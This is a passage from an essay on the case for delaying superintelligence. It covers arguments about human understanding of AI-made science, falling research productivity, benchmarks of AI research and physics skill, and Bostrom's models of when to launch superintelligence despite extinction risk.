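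Heidari and Mohseni's next two replies are less convincing in the case of a sick person. They say that using things nobody understands makes it harder to foresee and correct the consequences, and that humanity's survival may ultimately depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. Both points are reasonable for a power grid or a whole field of medicine, but they are poor reasons to make one patient wait for one drug.

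The last reply is a concession that when the need is extreme and the stakes are exceptional, scientists may let AI do both the investigation and the interpretation, and leave the understanding for later. People would still choose the goals. The people affected or their representatives must agree democratically to the use of AI in this way, scientists must disclose what they have done, and the results must get priority for later study.

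Heidari and Mohseni give no threshold for how exceptional the stakes have to be. The normal rules slow research, because scientists must understand a method before they adopt it and must reach their own conclusions about the results. If every common fatal disease counts as exceptional, the concession covers a large part of medicine. If not, some people will die waiting for scientists to understand their methods.

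They also admit that money and effort spent on explaining a successful treatment cannot go into finding the next one. But if AI is much better than chemists at finding drugs, as they assume, a chemist who spends a year explaining one drug may hardly delay the others. The rules lead to deaths mainly where they hold up the AI's work until the chemist has finished.

### The other objections

People have always relied on experts they can't check, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on AI is different, because a human expert understands the subject and will take questions, whereas there may be nobody who understands an AI's result. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that the usual theory of scientific collaboration requires trust, which is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. Ortmann, in *Of opaque oracles*,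 argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system such as AlphaFold2 without trusting it as they would a colleague, if trustworthy researchers have established that it is reliable. Ortmann may be right that a biologist who uses AlphaFold knows the protein's shape, but Heidari and Mohseni's argument still succeeds because it is about understanding. Ortmann's condition also requires people who can still test the system.

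Another objection is that scientists lose understanding all the time. Few physicists can derive every result their instruments rely on, and few researchers do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that these skills usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whereas AI can take over a skill without any human keeping it. AI can also take over the checking that would have exposed its mistakes. This is their most convincing reply because it can be applied to any skill that scientists have stopped practising, by asking who still has it.

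Heidari and Mohseni are less convincing on the suggestion that AI systems could join the scientific community, so that what they understand would count as part of its understanding. They reply that this would not be human understanding, which is true but won't persuade anyone who doubts that the understanding has to be human. They add that understanding serves human ends only when humans hold it. But a doctor's understanding of a drug serves a patient who has none, and an AI's could do the same. Their best answer is that the doctor is accountable and current AI systems are not, though they accept that this may change.

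The remaining objection is that an AI that knew human values perfectly could choose research questions better than people do. Heidari and Mohseni compare this AI to one that can predict elections. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because a government's authority comes from people actually voting. The comparison is good, but their appeal to the philosopher Philip Kitcher fits it badly. As *Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains, Kitcher's ideal depends on what people would decide if they were well informed and respected one another's preferences. Such an AI could calculate that without asking anyone. Keren (2013) argues in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* that there is no reason to adopt this hypothetical ideal anyway. Heidari and Mohseni's argument requires people to actually deliberate, and the election comparison supports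 that without Kitcher. But the comparison alone would leave people little to do, since a parliament could vote on research priorities once a year and let machines do the rest.

### The premise that delay would need

Heidari and Mohseni use these arguments to support rules for scientists. They oppose blanket bans on AI in research because bans would forgo legitimate uses and lead people to hide others, and they don't discuss stopping the development of AI. Their principle supports delay only with a further premise, such as that human efforts to understand a superintelligence would always fall short. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes such a future. It compares scientific AI to chess engines, whose play no human can match and whose reasoning doesn't fit human concepts. People might have theories that predict experiments very well but that no human can understand, and might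 need AI even to explain them.

Physicists have already seen a small example of this. Gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO look for tiny distortions of space by sending laser light along four-kilometre arms. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program to search for better layouts. Just ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, each with many settings. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the program found 50 designs that outperformed a planned successor to LIGO in simulations, even when the team had tuned the successor for the same task.

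Accounts differ on how well anyone understood these designs. Krenn and colleagues identified how several of the best ones work. In most of those they examined, for example, two lasers feed the arms separately, whereas LIGO splits a single beam between them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that the team needed months to understand one design, which sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring. The design probably used an idea that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. But Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that after half a year of analysis the team could calculate what the designs would do but still "failed to understand why they worked". Perhaps the physicists understood particular tricks but not how they fit together.

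People can also make such results easier to understand. Krenn's earlier programs designed experiments in quantum optics that usually took weeks to explain. Krenn and colleagues then built Theseus, which represents an experiment as a simple graph and removes every part it doesn't need. According to Krenn and Champion, physicists can usually understand its solutions immediately, and they have extended one of them to more complicated forms of quantum entanglement.

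None of these programs could explain anything, but a superintelligence could. It would by definition teach better than any human, because teaching is an intellectual task. Krenn and Champion propose building a "Teacher AI" that would explain machine discoveries, answer questions and set exercises. A curious person could learn even from the silent oracle, by asking it for the acceleration of a thousand different springs and finding the formula in the answers.

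Some results may still be too complicated for any human to understand, however good the teacher. Postponing superintelligence would leave people without those results and no closer to understanding them. It also wouldn't be a loss if machines made discoveries faster than people can absorb them, because people could understand a smaller share of what is known and still understand far more than they do now. Delay would protect understanding only if a superintelligence would otherwise reduce how much people understand.

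That could happen if people stopped learning. Krenn and Champion ask what would motivate scientists once they had gone from explorers to students. The programming experiment gives some reason to worry, but it tested existing AI, which people could still use under a ban on superintelligence. Examinations without AI would address the problem more directly than a ban would. A good AI teacher might also draw in people who never had the chance to study science. There is little evidence so far about which effect would be larger.

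A stronger argument for delay starts from a weakness that Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge. Their rules are meant for scientists and the institutions that train, fund and evaluate them, and AI companies do not have to follow those rules. A company with a superintelligence could publish results much faster than anyone could examine them, and most research might soon take place outside the rules. A law could require companies to release results in a form others can check and to pay for explaining them. Legislators would need time to write that law, and universities would need time to change how they train and examine people, so Heidari and Mohseni's argument could support a temporary delay while this was done. But delay could also postpone the discovery of new drugs, whereas the rules would let patients take a drug before chemists could explain it.

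## The case that superintelligence would speed up discovery

How much a delay would slow discovery depends partly on how well people would do without superintelligence. Many economists think human research is running into diminishing returns, so that each advance takes more people than the last. If they are right, waiting means learning things later and paying more for them. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King, who worked on the first robot scientists, argues that science must become much more productive to deal with problems such as climate change, cancer and future pandemics, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this.

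### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The four economists measured research productivity, the rate of progress per unit of research effort, by dividing a growth rate by the number of researchers behind it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

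Computer chips are the clearest example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" of research becoming less productive. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's Law. The pace hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, but keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity, meaning growth per unit of research effort, has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

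Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of medical research by dividing the years of life saved by the number of publications reporting clinical trials. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each publication on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over one. For breast cancer, it fell from about sixteen to less than one. But research productivity for both had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier before it gets harder. Counting publications is also a crude way to measure effort, because researchers can spread the same work over more papers.

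The economists explain these trends with a simple equation. Let *A* be the level of technology and *S* the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S* / *A*^*β*

where *α* is a constant and *β* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. As *A* rises, the same effort produces less growth. For growth to stay constant, *S* has to grow as fast as *A*^*β*, which grows *β* times as fast as *A*. In the long run, therefore,

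growth of ideas = growth of research effort / *β*

If *β* is 3, ideas grow 1% a year when research effort grows 3% a year, and 10% a year when effort grows 30%. But if the growth rate of effort jumped from 3% to 30%, the growth rate of ideas would take about seven years to climb from 1% to 5%, because the additional researchers accumulate gradually.

Bloom and colleagues estimate *β* at 3.4 for the American economy and 0.2 for chips. So chips are unusually easy to improve, and research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because the industry hired so many researchers.

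According to this equation, growth would decline towards zero if the number of human researchers stayed constant, and that number cannot grow forever unless the population does. Researchers would still make discoveries, but each advance would take longer than the one before. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy considers it possible that economic growth will slow to a halt over the next century or two.

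### Ideas or growth

Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of new ideas from economic growth, and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) instead counts patents, using records of all American firms from 1977 to 2021, and finds that patents per dollar of research spending rose. A firm that spent 10% more on research tended to obtain about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and about 4.8% more by 2016.

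Patents were also still associated with growth in a firm's sales per worker. The decline was in growth that patents did not account for. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes this decline to markets in which inventive firms no longer take enough customers from less productive ones. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation where Goldschlag works, points out that if this is the problem, adding millions of AI researchers may not raise growth much.

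Patents miss some discoveries, because nobody can patent a theorem or the distance to a galaxy. The medical figures are less open to this criticism because they count years of life rather than sales, although a treatment still has to reach patients before it saves anyone. If Fort and colleagues are right, human research is doing better than the advocates of superintelligence suppose. The advocates could still argue that machines would make science much faster, but not that science needs rescuing.

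### When machines do the research

Research effort counts the same in the equation whether people or machines supply it. Training a human scientist takes more than twenty years, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers can support. Research effort could therefore grow far faster than the population.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out what would happen at different levels of automation. They treat research as a set of tasks, such as reading, calculating and running experiments, and assume that a shortage of any one holds back the rest.

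Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in research and then stops advancing. Human researchers can all move to the other half, which puts twice as many people on each remaining task. Discovery speeds up for a while, but in the long run its growth rate returns to its earlier level, because the number of human researchers still limits it.

If AI instead takes over a fixed share of the remaining tasks every year, a constant number of researchers crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks. This has the same effect as a growing workforce, and the relation becomes

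growth of ideas = (growth of researchers + boost from automation) / *β*

If *β* is 3, the number of researchers grows 3% a year and the boost from automation is 6%, ideas would grow 3% a year, three times as fast as without automation. People would remain essential throughout, but they would do a smaller share of the work each year.

Once machines can do every research task, the number of people no longer limits research. More ideas make the economy richer, a richer economy builds more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that under some conditions growth then accelerates without limit, and technology becomes infinite in a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

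If people still produce all the goods, automated research leads to such an explosion only when *β* is below 1, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that it is above 3. In a version of the model where machines also help to produce goods, a *β* of 3 allows an explosion only if machines do more than two-thirds of that work. Someone has to build the laboratories and computers, so an explosion of discovery would probably need a great many robots as well as a superintelligence.

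### A century in a decade

The most famous forecast is milder than that. In October 2024, Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century" (*Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). The following year, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast more broadly that AI could produce a century of technological progress within a few years (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*).

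The growth equation gives an idea of how much research this would take, because it makes progress depend only on total effort, not on how that effort is spread over time. With *β* at 3 and effort growing 3% a year, a century of human research adds up to about 600 years of work at today's level. Doing it all in ten years would take about 60 times today's effort in an average year. Even if every human scientist kept working, people would do only about 2% of the research. If the forecast is right, then, machines would largely displace people in research, which matters to anyone who values human-led innovation, whether or not the machines are safe.

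Amodei, who runs a company that would sell such machines, doesn't expect unlimited acceleration, because he thinks additional intelligence brings diminishing returns. Lockwood, in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes him as open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. A critic in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will remain only slightly smarter than the smartest people for those five to ten years, and sees no reason why AI should stop improving there. On this view, Amodei's compressed century is a forecast about AI weaker than superintelligence, which could do more.

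Nobody can yet say whether the forecast is right, because it covers the period after "powerful AI" exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again defines this as an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". The systems of late 2026 meet part of that definition. They have proved famous conjectures in mathematics and, in experiments described below, match experts at some research tasks in physics and computing. Medicine is harder to judge, since a drug that an AI discovers in 2026 will normally take years to get through clinical trials.

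### The slowest part of the work

The main objection to these forecasts is that some of the work, such as clinical trials, cannot be hurried. Suppose a team spends 80 weeks of a 100-week project reading, planning, calculating and writing, and the other 20 waiting for cells to grow. An AI that did the first part 100 times faster would finish it in 0.8 weeks, but the cells would still need 20, so the project would take 20.8 weeks and be about 4.8 times faster overall. An AI 1,000 times as fast as people would raise this only to about 4.98, and no amount of intelligence applied to the first part could raise it above 5.

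To fit a century of such projects into a decade, the team would have to finish each one in 10 weeks, which means cutting the waiting time from 20 weeks to about 9. Aghion and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence. They think it uncontroversial that production requires physical tasks, and conclude that even an explosion of pure intelligence might have modest effects on the economy.

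The obvious reply is that a better scientist needs fewer experiments. *You Can't Skip Exploration* divides the output of research into three factors: how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. A faster mind helps little with the number of experiments if cells grow at their own pace, but a better mind can improve the other two factors. This has a large effect on the project with the cells:

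| Share of the experiments still needed | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.8 weeks | 4.8 times |
| Half | 10.8 weeks | 9.3 times |
| One in ten | 2.8 weeks | 36 times |

One reason to expect such savings, according to Amodei, is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the important discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. This is plausible, although a scientist who makes one great discovery also gets more money and better students, which make the next one easier. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* adds that an AI can compare a new hypothesis with far more past results than any one person can, which should improve the design of the next experiment even where laboratory work limits the speed of research.

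Good choices cannot remove every delay. To find out whether a drug harms children ten years after they take it, researchers have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the harm. A superintelligence might find such a sign, but it would need data from past patients to confirm that the sign was reliable.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can make do with fewer experiments in AI research, where an experiment usually means training a small model and testing it. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The researchers also had 24 human experts work in the same way, with the same 40 hours on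 a powerful chip, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. This estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times, because results varied greatly between tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

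If an AI had the same advantage in choosing experiments on cells, the 20 weeks of waiting would shrink to about 9, and the project would run about ten times faster, just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. But cells are much harder to study. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to give quick and reliable scores, which most laboratories don't have. When they hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The best human researchers measured the random variation early and ignored any smaller gains, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

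A scientist who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The simplest guess is that the score will be the same as last time. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of that guess and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

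An AI that is good at AI research could also bring superintelligence closer. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill on small, tidy tasks grows at the same rate as skill in the largest laboratories.

These results don't show that machines can come up with new kinds of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' chosen solutions with the published literature, and none contained a component that was new in itself. Most of the solutions from the more efficient runs combined known methods. The human experts' solutions had no new components either. About 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted a standard one, and 8% changed the structure of a borrowed component. With 40 hours of computing time and a fixed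 problem, neither people nor machines invented much, so the result is weak evidence that people will remain the ones who invent.

The experiment also left out the choice of problem, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing. Models judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, across 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. Agreement with experts is a debatable measure of taste, since the best proposals may be ones that most experts reject.

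### Calculating in physics

Results in theoretical physics show a similar gap between solving problems and choosing them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert would typically need about a day to solve one, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. Many were variations on published work. One required redoing a calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions and solving the new equations by computer, which took one of the physicists behind the original calculation about a day.

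OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right without human help. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions. Without internet access, it still solved 46. The only problem it never solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once, so a repeat might give slightly different scores, but the average cost of less than $3 a problem is a very large saving over a day of an expert's work.

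The problems were all well defined and had answers the physicists could check. Chandra and colleagues describe them as applying known techniques to extend a known result. Much of physics is the work that comes before this: building a theory, asking the right question about it, and turning that question into something a person or machine can calculate.

In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI agents are not good at noticing that a problem is too hard and switching to an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that physicists find dull. The team gives this as a reason AI had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by itself, but does not claim that these weaknesses will last. For now, the team's experience supports a middle position, in which machines can do the calculations far more cheaply than people, leaving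 physicists more time to decide what is worth calculating.

### From proteins to drugs

The best-known case of AI speeding up one step of research is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists traditionally found these shapes with slow laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography, which Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, describes as labour-intensive. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* puts AlphaFold's public database at more than 200 million proteins, far more than any team of crystallographers could have covered.

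But knowing the shapes of 200 million proteins is only one step toward new drugs. A chemist who knows the shape of a parasite's protein still has to find a molecule that blocks it, make sure the liver doesn't destroy the molecule, and test it on people. Past experience suggests that speeding up one step may not help the whole process much. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for new drugs fell by about 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, even though laboratories became far faster at sequencing DNA and screening compounds over the same period.

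Speeding up some steps may have left the slow ones to set the overall pace, as with the cells. An AI that can run a whole sequence of experiments might do better. The robot scientist Eve, which worked on the early stages of drug discovery, used the results of each round of tests to decide which compounds to test next. Such systems reduce the number of trials, which the table above suggests matters most. They don't shorten the human trials at the end, unless better predictions mean fewer drugs fail there.

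### More papers on fewer topics

AI is already spreading quickly through science. Jedlička reports that publications on or using AI in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. More publications don't necessarily mean faster discovery. In a 2026 *Nature* study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao and colleagues found that AI tools raise the output of the scientists who use them but narrow the range of topics that scientists study.

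The first half of that finding may partly reflect who uses AI, since ambitious scientists with large budgets may both publish more and adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing is a more serious problem for the case for speed. In the growth equation, every hour of research counts equally, but ten groups that rush to answer the same question learn less than ten groups that answer different ones. A field could look much more productive while neglecting the questions that would have led to its next big advance.

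*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* favours developing AI scientists but accepts that they could make research less varied. When many groups consult the same few models, they tend to arrive at the same methods. If AI also helps to judge grant applications and papers, it may reward those that resemble past successes. The essay proposes that institutions deliberately protect a variety of approaches.

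A superintelligence might narrow research less than today's tools do. Scientists crowd into popular topics partly because they have limited time and need results for their careers, whereas a machine with millions of copies could assign some of them to unpopular questions. But the copies would share their training, and any mistaken assumption in it could affect every field at once. Human scientists could check for such mistakes, provided that some of them still knew their subjects well enough to disagree with the machine.

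## The case that waiting costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, postponing it would lead to deaths it could have prevented, as well as delaying discoveries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning that such a machine might wipe out humanity, makes the most detailed argument of this kind. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people now alive should want someone to launch one. He finds that they would often do better to accept a substantial risk of extinction than to wait until the risk had almost gone.

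### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom argues that humanity, in deciding whether to build superintelligence, is like a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. The patient may die on the table but could also gain many healthy years. Each day without the operation carries a small chance of death, and these chances add up. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, but a roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

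The comparison suits Bostrom's question because he counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse. The comparison fits the actual choice less well, because a patient risks only one life and can refuse the operation, while a failed launch would also kill everyone who had refused.

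### Build now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never building one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

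(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33%. It would rise to 67% if each of those 60 years were also twice as good as a year is now. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred got it and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise to about 54 years and the limit would be about 25%.

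In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, and denied that the model makes a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only the point at which average life expectancy would stop rising. One reader objected that the model does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and a machine certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat these cases differently, and that some people care about unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

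### How long to wait

People could also build superintelligence later, when it is safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while one person in 40 dies each year from other causes. The best time to launch is when waiting a little longer would lose as much through these deaths as it would gain through lower risk.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year. After a year it is 18%, so the survivors' chance of a very long life has improved by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people have died in the meantime, and each lost an 80% chance of that long life, which is also a loss of 2 points when averaged across the population. The gain and loss are nearly equal from the start, so the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year gains 5 points and loses only 1.25,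 and the best delay is 9.4 years.

The general formula is

best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the present death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. When research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105, and the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at first.

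Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and research lowers it neither very fast nor very slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because too many people would die before the research helped much. If it falls by half each year, the best delay is 3.9 years, because research soon removes most of the risk.

However, the model's death rate of 2.5% a year is much too high for short delays. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die decades from now, in old age. At a death rate of 0.8%, the first year of waiting from a 20% risk would still gain 2 points but lose only about 0.6. The formula then gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the people now alive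 would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it would still be much longer than Bostrom's.

### Discounting and quality of life

Bostrom goes on to make the model more realistic. People may care less about the distant future, so he discounts later years by 3% a year. Life with superintelligence may be better, so he counts each year of it as two present years. And ten more years may matter more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would otherwise die at 1,390, so he lets additional years count for less. These are his best delays when research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it:

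| Model | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounted by 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Later life twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years count for less | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delays because it removes most of the value of the extra centuries, while death next year remains almost as bad as before. A better life afterwards shortens the delays, but only up to a point. Once that life is good enough, the main concern is living to see it, and making it a thousand times better changes little.

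None of these changes makes Bostrom's answer very cautious. In the last row, someone who starts from a 50% risk waits more than eight years and then launches a machine that still has about a 20% chance of killing everyone.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom also distinguishes the time before anyone can build human-level general AI from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of such a pause, when researchers can test the actual system and use its help.

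Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the technology quickly and then pause. In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, and then slows to 5% and eventually 2%. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. If developers could also choose how quickly to build the system, they would do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

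The advice depends heavily on the 70% and the 25%, which Bostrom assumed rather than measured. It also requires someone to stop at the right moment. Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare this to catching a falling knife, where grabbing too early or too late does great harm. Developers under competitive pressure may not be able to stop for 1.3 years, and Bostrom himself says the leading company is only a few months ahead.

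Safety tests would help researchers decide when to launch. In a version of the same scenario where nobody knows the initial risk, Bostrom has researchers test the system repeatedly and launch only when the results are good enough. The average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and the average risk at launch falls from about 20% to 17%.

Rushing to build a machine that could replace human researchers, and delaying only once it exists, gives up years in which people would still lead research. This is a particular drawback for someone who values human-led innovation.

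Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. If a pause comes too early, people may be unwilling to pause again when it is needed more. Development may move to militaries or to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause may also become a permanent ban, which Bostrom counts as a failure but an advocate of human-led innovation might welcome.

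### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person, because someone with little time left loses more by waiting. Suppose again that research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, a person who expects to live another 10 years should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 48%, while a person who expects to live another 60 should want to wait until the risk falls to about 13%. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a launch and more to gain.

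Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this is a reason to launch sooner, since the interests of the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. He adds that the younger populations of poor countries don't reverse this argument, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

One objection is that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. The old would then have little to gain from an early launch, while the young could lose most of their lives, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom thinks 70 years seem enough only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence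 that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom discusses grandparents who would rather wait for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks young people's wish for their parents to live would roughly offset this preference.

### What displacement does to the sum

Bostrom's models leave out what people would lose if machines took over discovery, but his choice between building now and never building can easily include it. The following arithmetic is an extension of his model and does not come from his paper. Let *L* be the years people have left without superintelligence, *M* the years they would have with it, and *q* the quality of a year in which machines have displaced them, compared with a year now. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which building superintelligence and never building it have equal expected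 value:

break-even risk = 1 − *L* / (*M* × *q*)

With Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years, the break-even risk is 97.1% if displacement doesn't make people's lives any worse (*q* = 1), and 94.3% if it makes every later year only half as good (*q* = 0.5). The difference is less than 3 percentage points because 1,400 years at half quality are still worth 700 present years. Even if superintelligence were certain to be safe, people would do better without it only if a displaced life were less than 3% as good as a present one.

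Even *q* = 0.5 is probably too low as an average, since few people make discoveries for a living. If one person in a hundred lost half the quality of their life and nobody else lost anything, *q* would be 0.995.

The result is less one-sided if the gain in years is smaller. With *M* at 60 years and *q* at 0.5, the later life is worth 30 present years, so people would do better to keep their 40 even if the machine were perfectly safe. Discounting has a similar effect. At 3% a year, the 40 years people have now are worth about 18 undiscounted years and the 1,400 years about 33. Halving the 33 leaves about 16, which is less than the 18. So displacement matters little in this kind of model only if superintelligence makes life enormously longer and people value the distant centuries as much as next year.

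A defender of human achievement could accept all these figures and still reject the model. The model treats discovery as something that makes an individual's years more pleasant or satisfying, so enough extra years can always make up for losing it. The defender may believe that a civilisation should understand and create things for itself, and that no number of comfortable years could replace this. It would not matter to them that few people do research, just as a country's literature can be valuable even though few of its citizens write novels.

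Bostrom doesn't seem to find this worrying. One commenter reports asking him whether a better theory of value would count great works of science and art, and says he replied that "if we survive, there will be plenty of time for guitars and crayons." That reply works only if art and science would keep their present value as pastimes, which the defender doubts. When another critic said that people might want to live in a world they understand, Bostrom answered that AI could explain it better and perhaps improve people's minds, and that most people already don't understand most technology.

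The deaths still count against delay even if we reject the model. If a superintelligence were known to be safe, waiting wouldn't make it any safer, and as many as 62 million people a year could die because of a delay meant only to preserve human discovery. An advocate of delay who says that achievement can't be measured in years of life still has to explain to a dying person why it justifies the wait.

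### The people Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future generations. Introducing the online version, he says he had planned to analyse which timing would minimise the risk of extinction, but set this aside because the paper was already too long. He adds that any overall judgement would have to include such factors. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. In the discussion, he says he would not call the person-affecting view correct, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics.

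Giving future people even a little weight changes the result. One reader reran the simplest timing model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. The people who waited could still expect about 1,000 years of life. If they would give up half their life expectancy, the delay would be at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

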